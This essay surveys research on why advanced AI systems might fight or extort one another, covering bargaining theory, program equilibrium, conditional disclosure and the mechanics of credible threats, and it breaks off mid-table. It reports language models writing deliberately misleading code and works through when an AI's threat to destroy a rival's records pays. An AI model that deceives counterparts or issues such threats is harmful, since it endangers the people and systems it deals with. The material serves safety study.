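# Conflict and Extortion Among Advanced AI Systems as a Cause of Both Extinction and Suffering

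## What suffering risks and extinction risks have to do with conflict

Powerful AI systems may come to bargain with one another over territory, energy, computing power or political control, either for themselves or for the firms and states that run them. Some researchers argue that a single failed bargain between sufficiently powerful systems could lead to fighting that kills everyone. The same failure could instead lead one party to carry out a threat to cause suffering because the other side refused to yield. People usually treat extinction and suffering as separate dangers and work on them separately.

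Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. It is narrower than "existential risk", which many writers extend to futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates permanently. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on extinction because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. They leave open whether humanity would count as extinct if digital copies of human minds outlived the last biological human.

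A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. By 2020 the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*), but *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. A civilisation that spread through space or ran enormous numbers of digital minds might cause that much suffering. Part of the case for s-risks therefore depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

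Whether an outcome counts as an s-risk also depends on what its suffering is compared with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, at first used all the suffering on Earth so far. Two readers pointed out that this definition would seem to include a civilisation on a great many planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has now, and an intergalactic civilisation that spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations or games containing beings that suffer. The Center later switched to suffering that is significant relative to what one should expect in the future as a whole. The older measure is simpler to work with, but under it an s-risk could be a small part of a large and mostly good future. The worry about conflict is about something worse, where somebody is trying to produce suffering.

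### Suffering as a side effect and suffering on purpose

Agential suffering is suffering that an agent causes on purpose. A kidnapper who hurts a hostage because the ransom did not arrive causes this kind of suffering, since the threat depended on the hostage being hurt. A factory farm, by contrast, causes suffering as a side effect, because the farmer wants cheap eggs and would take them from hens that felt nothing. Sadism, hatred and the wish for revenge can all produce agential suffering, and Baumann adds that one side in an escalating war might threaten the worst outcome it can bring about to make the other yield.

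People who worry about s-risks focus on conflict because most goals an AI could have have nothing to do with suffering. An AI built to cover the planet in solar panels might kill people for their land, but it would gain nothing by tormenting them. The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, argued in a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda that an amoral AI would have little reason to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist, and that conflict in which threats are carried out was the most plausible source of such a reason. Another reader replied that side effects alone could add up to more suffering than Earth has now. The editor accepted this and narrowed the claim to the largest s-risks, those in which something is optimising for suffering.

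The argument looks sound if it is restricted to agential suffering, although a cruel human ruler or an error in training could also create a motive to inflict it. An AI could cause extinction through indifference alone. Conflict is therefore one of several possible causes of extinction, and perhaps the main cause of agential suffering.

### Why different rankings lead to different work

If an s-risk were a hundred times less likely than extinction, it would have to be a hundred times worse to have the same expected harm. Anyone choosing what to work on would still have to ask which risk an extra year of effort would reduce more. People disagree about how likely each risk is, how bad it would be, and how much more work would reduce it.

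80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, focuses on extinction partly because it guesses that s-risks are much less likely. It also thinks that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks, which makes the guess hard to check. The low probability matters less on some moral views. DiGiovanni describes "suffering-focused" views, the strictest of which hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) relays a comparison between merely preventing extinction and buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include s-risks. People who expect the future to go well will want more tickets, while those who most fear the worst outcomes will first want to make them less likely.

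The split shows up in attitudes to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes or values. Many people who put extinction first regard alignment as the central problem. DiGiovanni thinks that solving it is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks from AI, and doubts that extra work on it reliably helps. An intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its overseers want, is dangerous in the hands of a sadistic dictator because it obeys. An attempt at value alignment, which aims to give an AI human values as its own goals, might almost succeed and produce a system that gives suffering great weight but tries to increase it instead of reducing it.

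The newsletter editor said that focusing on conflict research makes sense if s-risks are far worse than extinction. If they are only somewhat worse, the editor thought other safety research would probably do more good, since an AI that simply does not care about people seems both more likely and easier to address by technical means. Not everyone accepts that second judgement, and one reason for the interest in conflict is that preventing it might reduce both s-risks and extinction risk.

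### Threats, offers and commitments

A miller tells a baker, "Pay me 50 dollars and I will deliver a sack of flour, otherwise I will not." A second visitor says, "Pay me 50 dollars, otherwise I will break your window." The two proposals have the same form and the same price, but refusing the miller leaves the baker no worse off than before the miller called, while refusing the second visitor leaves the baker with a broken window. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener states the general rule in his encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. An offer proposes to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat proposes to make them worse off if they do not. Both need a baseline, which is how things would otherwise have gone.

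A threat, in the sense that matters for AI conflict, is a conditional announcement that one will harm the target unless it complies, where one would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. The second visitor has no quarrel with the window. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or concessions. The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the order of preferences that makes a situation extortion:

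- For the extorter, being paid is better than never having made the threat, and carrying the threat out is worse than either letting it drop or never having made it.
- For the victim, paying is worse than never having met the extorter, and so is suffering the harm.

The victim must also prefer paying to suffering the harm, or the threat will not work. An executed threat, which the threatener carries out because the victim did not comply, therefore leaves both sides worse off than if nobody had made it. The visitor has risked arrest for nothing, and the baker has a broken window.

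In practice people argue about the baseline. For example, *extortion and trade negotiations* describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet Union assumed that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each could see the other as departing from normal conduct. Kiener discusses a harder case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The promise is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Human societies settle many such disputes by custom and law, but two AI systems with no shared history might have little custom to draw on, and each could sincerely regard its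 own demand as fair trade and the other's as extortion.

Since the visitor would rather not break the window, the baker might reasonably call the bluff. A commitment would make the threat more believable, because it binds one's own future action in a way that others can rely on or verify. Much of commerce depends on commitment, because a contract that a court will enforce lets strangers trade. Extorters would find it useful too, but Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the law typically doesn't let them commit this way, so a threatener cannot publicly ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. AI systems that can inspect one another's workings, or rewrite their own, might be able to commit themselves without any court, which would make it easier both to keep promises and to make threats believable.

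### Who might be in conflict

The parties could be AI systems pursuing their own differing goals, or AI systems that faithfully serve rival firms or states. Intent alignment does not rule out conflict between the latter, because obedient systems will pursue incompatible goals if their governments do, and will try to threaten the other side if their overseers want them to. Clifton adds that the AI need not be an agent, because people using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to reach agreement with equally catastrophic results.

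An AI could also be in conflict with humanity as a whole, and it may be so much more powerful that there is little real bargaining. If people can still damage its interests or supply something it needs, it has a reason to deal with them. Otherwise, it can take what it wants, and extinction may follow without any threat or negotiation.

The number of such powers matters. Writers on AI strategy call a world with several of them multipolar and a world with one dominant power unipolar. Clifton grants that a unipolar world looks safer at first, since a single dominant actor has no equal to fight. However, that advantage begins only once the actor has become dominant, and scholars of international relations have long debated which distributions of power among states are most peaceful without reaching a simple answer. A unipolar world also carries a risk unrelated to bargaining, because nobody could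 stop the one power if it were cruel or indifferent to human survival.

### Two research agendas

People concerned with suffering risks and people concerned with extinction risks began studying AI conflict at almost the same time. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk explained its research agenda by saying that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Such a threat puts pressure on an altruist by proposing to hurt others the altruist cares about. The Center cited the Cold War as a precedent. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering weighted by its probability, so an unlikely event can rank near the top if it would cause enough suffering. The Center's ranking is a judgement and is not based on estimated probabilities.

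The agenda itself, which Clifton published in January 2020, has a broader appeal because its argument doesn't require readers to rank suffering above everything else. It concerns "cooperation failures", meaning interactions that destroy a great deal of value that the parties could have kept, including wars and executed threats. Clifton expects AI to raise the stakes partly because more capable parties have more to destroy, and partly because AI may change how well parties can commit themselves, modify themselves or build successors, and predict one another.

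ARCHES, which Critch and Krueger published five months later, starts from the risk of human extinction. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could not stop. Humans need breathable air, water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines do not, so most ways such technology might change the planet would kill us unless somebody took great care. So far, the argument would apply even to a single AI built by a single team.

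Critch and Krueger then ask how long there would be only one such system. Outsiders would want a share in controlling a system that powerful, and its makers might disagree over how to use it. The makers could also profit from selling copies, and other laboratories would have strong incentives to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the multiplicity thesis. They conclude that research on how one person can direct one AI is not enough preparation for a world in which many people direct many AIs. They present this as a precaution and make no forecast. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a reason for optimism. As a reason for concern, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when rival firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce a sudden collapse. They also describe how a war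 among humans could weaken humanity until people could no longer live with an AI system that they had previously been able to live with, even though the system itself had not changed.

ARCHES excludes futures in which humans survive but fare badly, so deliberately inflicted suffering plays no part in its argument. Yet some of its specific research directions overlap with Clifton's. Both agendas recommend studying "program equilibrium", a branch of game theory in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Clifton wanted to know how this transparency would affect promises and threats, while Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether humans, whose minds can't be read that way, would still have a role among machines that had learned to trust one another.

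## Why capable AI systems might fight instead of striking a deal

Two sides in a war would both do better to agree beforehand on the division of land or power that the war ends in, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. They usually know in advance that there will be losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who understand this still fail to make a deal. Fearon accepted that some leaders are irrational, and that others benefit from wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but wanted to know whether wars would still happen without either problem. The answer matters for AI because if wars came only from stupidity, anger and bad government, we could expect sufficiently capable AI systems to avoid them.

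### The deals that beat war

Suppose A and B, two AI systems or two states that rely on them, both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Together they expect 80 from fighting over something worth 100. Any split that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is better for both, so A's share can be anywhere between 50 and 70.

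In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then both prefer any deal that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of the war, so more destructive weapons make it wider. If war cost each side 50 instead of 10, A would accept anything above 10, and B would rather give up the whole territory than fight. On this reasoning, a war that could kill everyone ought to be the easiest kind to avoid.

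In the example, nobody stops A from fighting and A expects to come out 50 ahead, but A would still rather have 60 for certain. This undermines the common claims that states fight because no world government stops them, or because each side expects to gain more than it loses.

The result depends on the parties not liking to gamble. A leader who prefers a 50% chance of everything, and otherwise nothing, to a guaranteed half might choose war over any deal. Fearon thought few leaders had this preference, with Hitler as a possible exception. AI systems' preferences are harder to guess because their attitude to risk would depend on how their developers trained them.

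A deal may also fail because the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon doubted that indivisibility is often the obstacle, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and a loser with an army may prefer to fight.

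### Secrets and bluffing

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts its own at 0.6. A will not take less than 80 − 10 = 70, and B will not take less than 60 − 10 = 50. Together they want 120 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. If each side expected to lose 25 from fighting instead of 10, A would settle for 55 and B for 35, and they could still agree despite their different estimates. Disagreement about who would win rules out a deal only when the parties' combined overconfidence is larger than their combined losses from war.

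Fearon assumes, following the economist John Harsanyi, that rational parties with the same evidence would arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, each must have private information, something it knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of its strength, because they were holding out largely because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

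Anyone who holds a secret way into a rival's computers has the same difficulty, since proving that it works lets the rival close it.

The parties can also agree about strength but be unsure of each other's resolve. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A does not know what war would cost B. There is a 75% chance that the cost is 30 and a 25% chance that it is 10. B accepts a demand whenever it would do no better by fighting. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts if its cost is 30 and fights if its cost is 10. War is worth 50 to A, so demanding 90 is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 on average, compared with 70 for the safer demand. A therefore demands 90, knowingly accepting a 25% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

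A should ignore anything B says about how much it would lose by fighting. B would claim that it would lose little whether or not that was true, because it would get 30 instead of 10 if A believed it. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining, talk that requires no sacrifice changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demands at random. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a party has to do something that a bluffer would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its troops, and that can cause the war.

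We don't know how much of this would apply to very capable AI systems. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as evidence that the opponent was militarily stronger, although rational leaders should draw that inference. Much of the overconfidence before wars may therefore come from poor reasoning rather than from secrets. Better reasoners could avoid that part of the problem, but they would have as much reason to bluff as anyone else.

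### Promises that the stronger side will break

Two parties can agree about everything and still fight if their relative power is about to change. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year and stay there. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If B waits a year, the remaining income is 90, and it can expect 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 from a war. B would then rather surrender everything than fight, so A could demand everything. Before then, A can hand over only this year's 10. Since 30 is more than 10, B attacks.

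A would be willing to promise B 4 a year for ten years. That would give B 40 and leave A with 60, and both would be better off than in a war. But next year A would have no reason to keep the promise, and both of them know it. B attacks now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack.

Fearon's own version of the model has no final year and discounts each later period by a factor δ. If A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)². Roughly, B attacks when the power it is about to lose is large compared with the harm it would suffer in a war. A rising party can sometimes prevent the attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were sometimes willing to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI developer about to overtake a rival might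 share computing power for the same reason, although it would be giving up the lead it had worked for.

A deal is even harder to reach when what is in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders thought Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war. AI systems bargaining over data centres would face the same problem, because whichever gained the computing power would be stronger in the next negotiation.

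A large advantage from striking first can also prevent either side from credibly promising not to attack. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A would then need at least 65 to leave B alone, and B would need at least 45 to leave A alone. Together they would need 110, which is again more than there is to divide. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that advantages this large have caused many wars on their own. Smaller advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

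### Two commitments that cannot both stand

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Whoever swerves is humiliated, but if neither swerves, both get their worst outcome. Bargaining is similar whenever several deals would be acceptable to both parties and each can commit to insisting on the one it likes best.

In the original example, A wins with probability 0.6, each side loses 10 by fighting, and both know this. Now each side must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay flexible or commit to a tough demand. A's tough demand is 68 and B's is 48.

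| | B stays flexible | B commits to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 52, B gets 48 |
| **A commits to 68** | A gets 68, B gets 32 | War: A expects 50, B expects 30 |

Either demand would be acceptable by itself, but together they come to 116, so the commitments are incompatible, meaning the parties cannot both meet them without conflict. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the other will stay flexible. Committing is then worth 59 to A on average, compared with 56 for staying flexible. For B the figures are 39 and 36. Both therefore commit, and because their commitments are binding, they go to war even though neither was hiding anything about its strength.

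With these numbers, a side can expect to gain by committing whenever the chance that the other will yield is above 20%. If each side lost 50 in a war, the chance would have to be above 84%. The prospect of a terrible war should therefore make the parties more careful, but it will not deter one that is confident enough that the other will yield. They may also race to commit first, each hoping the other will see the commitment in time and yield.

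### A nearly complete list of causes

Fearon's explanations for war do not include a failure to coordinate, because he assumed that rational states would find a good equilibrium if there was one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can do better by changing only its own. He thought it far-fetched that two states would go to war for that reason alone, but he was discussing a game in which both sides want the same outcome, and in Chicken they want different ones.

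Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, dropped the assumption. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's. Clifton and his co-authors assume only that each AGI maximises expected utility, meaning it weighs the possible results of each action by their probability and picks the action with the best average by its own standards. They call a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for every party. The main causes they identify are private information that the parties cannot or will not disclose, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination. Incompatible commitments are their central example of how miscoordination could become catastrophic.

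They believe this list is exhaustive "except for a few implausible edge cases", and they argue for this informally. In 2010 Kalai and colleagues proved that when parties have no secrets, can make their commitments depend on one another's, and can act on a shared random draw, any efficient outcome that gives everyone more than they could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if all the equilibria are wasteful, the parties must have secrets, be unable to commit, or be unable to allocate an indivisible prize by lot.

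In the remaining conflicts, a good equilibrium exists but the parties fail to reach it. They may guess wrongly about each other's strategies, as in Chicken. They may settle into a worse equilibrium, which Clifton and colleagues think unlikely. Or one party may refuse to cooperate with anyone because it fears meeting someone who punishes cooperators. Clifton and colleagues call this last case implausible, but it is compatible with maximising expected utility.

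The argument seems right, but it has limits. The list is nearly complete because each entry is a way for one of the requirements of a deal to fail, but for the same reason it doesn't show how often each failure happens. Fearon conceded that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present, so they cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, the list may help people make AI conflict less likely but not predict when it will break out.

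The definition of conflict is also very broad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a similar one and counts the overuse of a shared natural resource as conflict. Most failures of this kind would not be catastrophes. But the list leaves out fights that at least one party does not consider costly, for instance because it is spiteful and values harm to its opponent.

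### Machines that can read each other

The main reason to hope that AI systems would fight less than states do is that they might be able to let others examine their code, or copies of themselves. This would be close to opening their minds for inspection, which governments cannot do with their leaders.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how letting players' programs read each other could help. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 0 each when they could have had 2. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed the game using this approach, which is called program equilibrium and appears in both 2020 agendas. One program cooperates with exact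 copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 0, because the opponent's program then defects.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Although each program's decision depends on the other's, Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two such programs will both find the proof they need if they can search through long enough proofs.

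Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used computer-checked proofs to determine the outcomes of nearly all the pairings among eight programs. They found some equilibria in which both players always cooperate, some in which neither ever does, and one in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. When they simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating.

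They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In one set of simulations, the programs required 80% confidence that they were facing a program they would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, every population cooperated fully. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. If real AI systems behaved in the same way, transparency might improve a good deal without producing any cooperation until it passed some threshold. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that toy programs like theirs differ greatly from large neural networks.

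Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and newer models would probably do better. They also had models write programs after seeing their opponent's program from the previous round. Models instructed to deceive often tried to exploit their opponents, and sometimes wrote code designed to mislead. In an evolutionary simulation based on the results, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

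These strategies were short pieces of Python, which is far easier to read than the billions of numbers in a neural network. Formal proofs about a whole network may never be practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a looser substitute, in which language models approximately interpret one another's programs. This may be good enough for trade, but it gives an AI system little reason to trust a rival that could destroy it.

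AI systems could also settle a dispute by building a new system together and giving it the goal of carrying out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues call this a "value handshake". In the example of the ten-year territory, A and B could give the land to a joint successor that paid B 4 a year. A's growing strength would then no longer matter, as long as A could not overpower the successor, so they would have to give the successor enough power of its own to resist A.

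### Revealing secrets on condition

Inspecting code and building a successor help prevent broken promises, but a party may still want to keep its secrets. According to one hopeful argument, parties will reveal their secrets voluntarily, through a process economists call unravelling. If parties can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so, because weaker opponents will then give in. The next strongest will follow, since staying silent would now make them look weaker than they are, and so on down the line.

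Unravelling can fail when a party cannot prove one thing without revealing another. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory. One of them may have a strong army, but it also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who see the army will also learn where the weak point is. Suppose the other country would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 15 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would gain 10 for certain. The first country therefore refuses the inspection even if its army is strong, and if its rival thinks the army is probably weak, they end up at war.

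DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposed solution is to reveal the secret only to a party that has already bound itself not to misuse it. Each party submits a device, in practice a program, that examines the other's device and then determines what to reveal and how to act. The strong country's device would open the bases to inspectors only if the rival's device had committed the rival to a fair split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and keep the rival's payoff as low as possible.

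DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such devices, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each party, knowing its own secrets, expects at least as much from it as it could get if the others were doing their best to punish it. So there is always an efficient equilibrium, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. These outcomes are equilibria because a party that submits a different device learns no secrets and receives the punishment, and by assumption it does no better under the punishment than under the agreement.

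An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered parties that could make conditional commitments but could not prove their secrets. It had to exclude any agreement under which a party would gain by lying, and in some bargaining problems this rules out every efficient agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop the restriction because a party in their model can disclose its true secret or stay silent, but cannot disclose a false one.

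They also wrote a program that does this approximately. Programs that wait to see whether the others will disclose could wait forever, so theirs cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which eventually ends the waiting. This makes it slightly exploitable, but a player who cheats could gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

A rival who reads the program might still find the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself into a sealed environment, where the copies read one another completely and report back only what their devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

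### Why the deal may still not happen

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that AI systems would reach it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an upper limit on how well rational parties could cooperate. It requires a degree of transparency and commitment that neither human institutions nor AI systems had when they wrote the paper.

The most dangerous period may come early, if several AGIs are developing quickly and are still opaque to one another. Each could build a more transparent successor, but one that took the time and effort to do so might fall fatally behind. Clifton and colleagues also worry that early systems might be able to start a devastating conflict well before they could design successors, examine an opponent's workings or think carefully about their own future disputes. Until then, they would be little better than humans at solving problems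 of secrecy and trust. Nobody knows whether abilities will arrive in this order, but there is a precedent in nuclear weapons, which states built years before they had satellites that could count each other's missiles.

Verification may remain difficult even later. A party that shows its code has to prove that it is running that code. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that systems from separate developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated on purpose. Clifton and colleagues add that some limits may be permanent, because a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that it could be discovered only by running computationally demanding simulations of the civilisation's behaviour.

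Partial progress could increase the total losses from conflict. If AI systems become better at making credible commitments but not at much else, they may more often commit to carrying out threats. Clifton and colleagues say that internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this, but they do not include the models, so their claim is better treated as a reason for caution than as a finding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that the rivalry that leads to conflict also leads people to adopt AI to gain an advantage, so AI could make conflicts faster and larger even though it could also help mediate them.

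The problem in the game of Chicken is the hardest to remove. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is efficient, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices could support any of them, but the parties have to choose the same one. If A's device is set to accept no less than 68 and B's no less than 48, perfect transparency only lets each party confirm that the other is committed. However good agents are at proving things, they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

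*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which AI models failed to coordinate because they followed different conventions, even though their interests didn't conflict. The researchers trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, so one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The two specially trained models could have solved the problem by talking, but parties that each prefer their own convention would find that harder.

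Conditional commitments might still reduce the damage. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could attach a fallback to each commitment, so that if their demands are incompatible, they move on to another bargaining procedure, and then to another if that one fails. Suppose A and B had both agreed to split the difference whenever their demands clashed. If A demanded 68 and B demanded 48, A would get 60 and B would get 40, and there would be no war. However, a party that expected this rule would have a reason to start by demanding 90, and the rule works only if both have adopted it before they commit. Clifton and colleagues also point to safe Pareto improvements, which are fallbacks designed to leave no party worse off.

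## How threats work and why some are carried out

The demands for 68 and 48 in the game of Chicken were unconditional, whereas a threat is a commitment that depends on what the other side does. The threatener hopes never to have to keep it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser "I will call the police" is giving a warning, because the landowner would want to call them if the trespasser stayed. "I will shoot you" is a threat, because few landowners would want to do it.

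### From demand to execution

Suppose A and B are AI systems working for rival firms. A demands computing time worth 10 and threatens to destroy some of B's records if B refuses. If A destroyed them, B would lose 50, and A would lose 2 because other firms would become warier of dealing with it. B then complies or resists, and A decides whether to punish. The economist Ellsberg arranged the choices in a table like this one in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959.

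| | A does not punish | A punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **B complies** | A gains 10, B loses 10 | A gains 8, B loses 60 |
| **B resists** | Nothing changes | A loses 2, B loses 50 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 better off not punishing. If A is still free to choose and B knows these numbers, B should resist and A won't punish. Ellsberg thought threats generally have this built-in implausibility.

B can have reason to comply even if it is not certain that A would punish it. B loses 10 by complying and, on average, 50 times the chance of punishment by resisting, so it should comply if it puts that chance above 20%. A larger demand requires a more believable threat. If A demanded 45 instead of 10, B should comply only if it put the chance above 90%.

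A threat can succeed even when it is barely credible. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a woman who put a glass of clear liquid on a bank counter in December 1958, with a note saying it was acid. Throwing it would only have brought her a longer prison sentence, so the teller could have refused. But the money did not belong to the teller, and the robber might not have been weighing the consequences carefully. The teller handed over the money. The police caught the woman at a second robbery, where her glass held tap water.

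The top row of the table also matters because B will comply only if it expects A to leave the records alone afterwards. A threat therefore usually needs a promise attached. Schelling's example is the hunt for spies, in which a government that threatens relentless pursuit must also promise immunity to those who come forward. *Credible commitments* points out that a promise is a burden to its maker when it works, because it must then be kept, whereas a threat is a burden when it fails and must be carried out.

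### How threateners make themselves believable

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat credible. Threateners can commit themselves irrevocably, stake something they will lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler appeared irrational because he actually was.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates a forfeit with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to lose $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the buyer would walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

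A forfeit works only if it is larger than what A would lose by carrying out the threat. A would lose 2 by destroying B's records, so it would have to stake more than 2 on doing so. If A would lose 40 by destroying them, it would have to stake more than 40, and it might own nothing that valuable. Other things equal, a threat is easier to make believable when the threatener would lose less by carrying it out.

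Threateners can also hand the decision to somebody who would not mind carrying out the threat. Schelling mentions giving the power to punish to sadists, and says an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A threat is more credible if its terms leave little room for judgement, since a victim who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it to back out. Dividing the threat into instalments also makes it easier to believe. A government might not believe that a donor will cut off all its aid, but it may believe that the donor will make a small cut each time the government misuses funds, especially after the first cut.

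Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. A program that B can read and A cannot alter would give A such a way. A would not need to set up a penalty for backing down, since it could not choose later whether to follow through.

### When a threat pays

Let D be what A gains if B yields, C what it costs A to carry out the threat, and p the chance that B yields. If A has fully committed itself, it gains D with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. The threat is worth making when

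pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + D).

With D = 10 and C = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. The threat is therefore worth making even against a target that refuses 80% of the time. A's successes gain it 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average and its failures lose it 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, for a net gain of 0.4. B loses 42 on average, because A destroys the records four times out of five.

The table below keeps D at 10 and varies the cost of execution.

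| Cost to A of carrying out the threat | Lowest chance of yielding at which the threat pays | Highest rate of execution at which it still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% |
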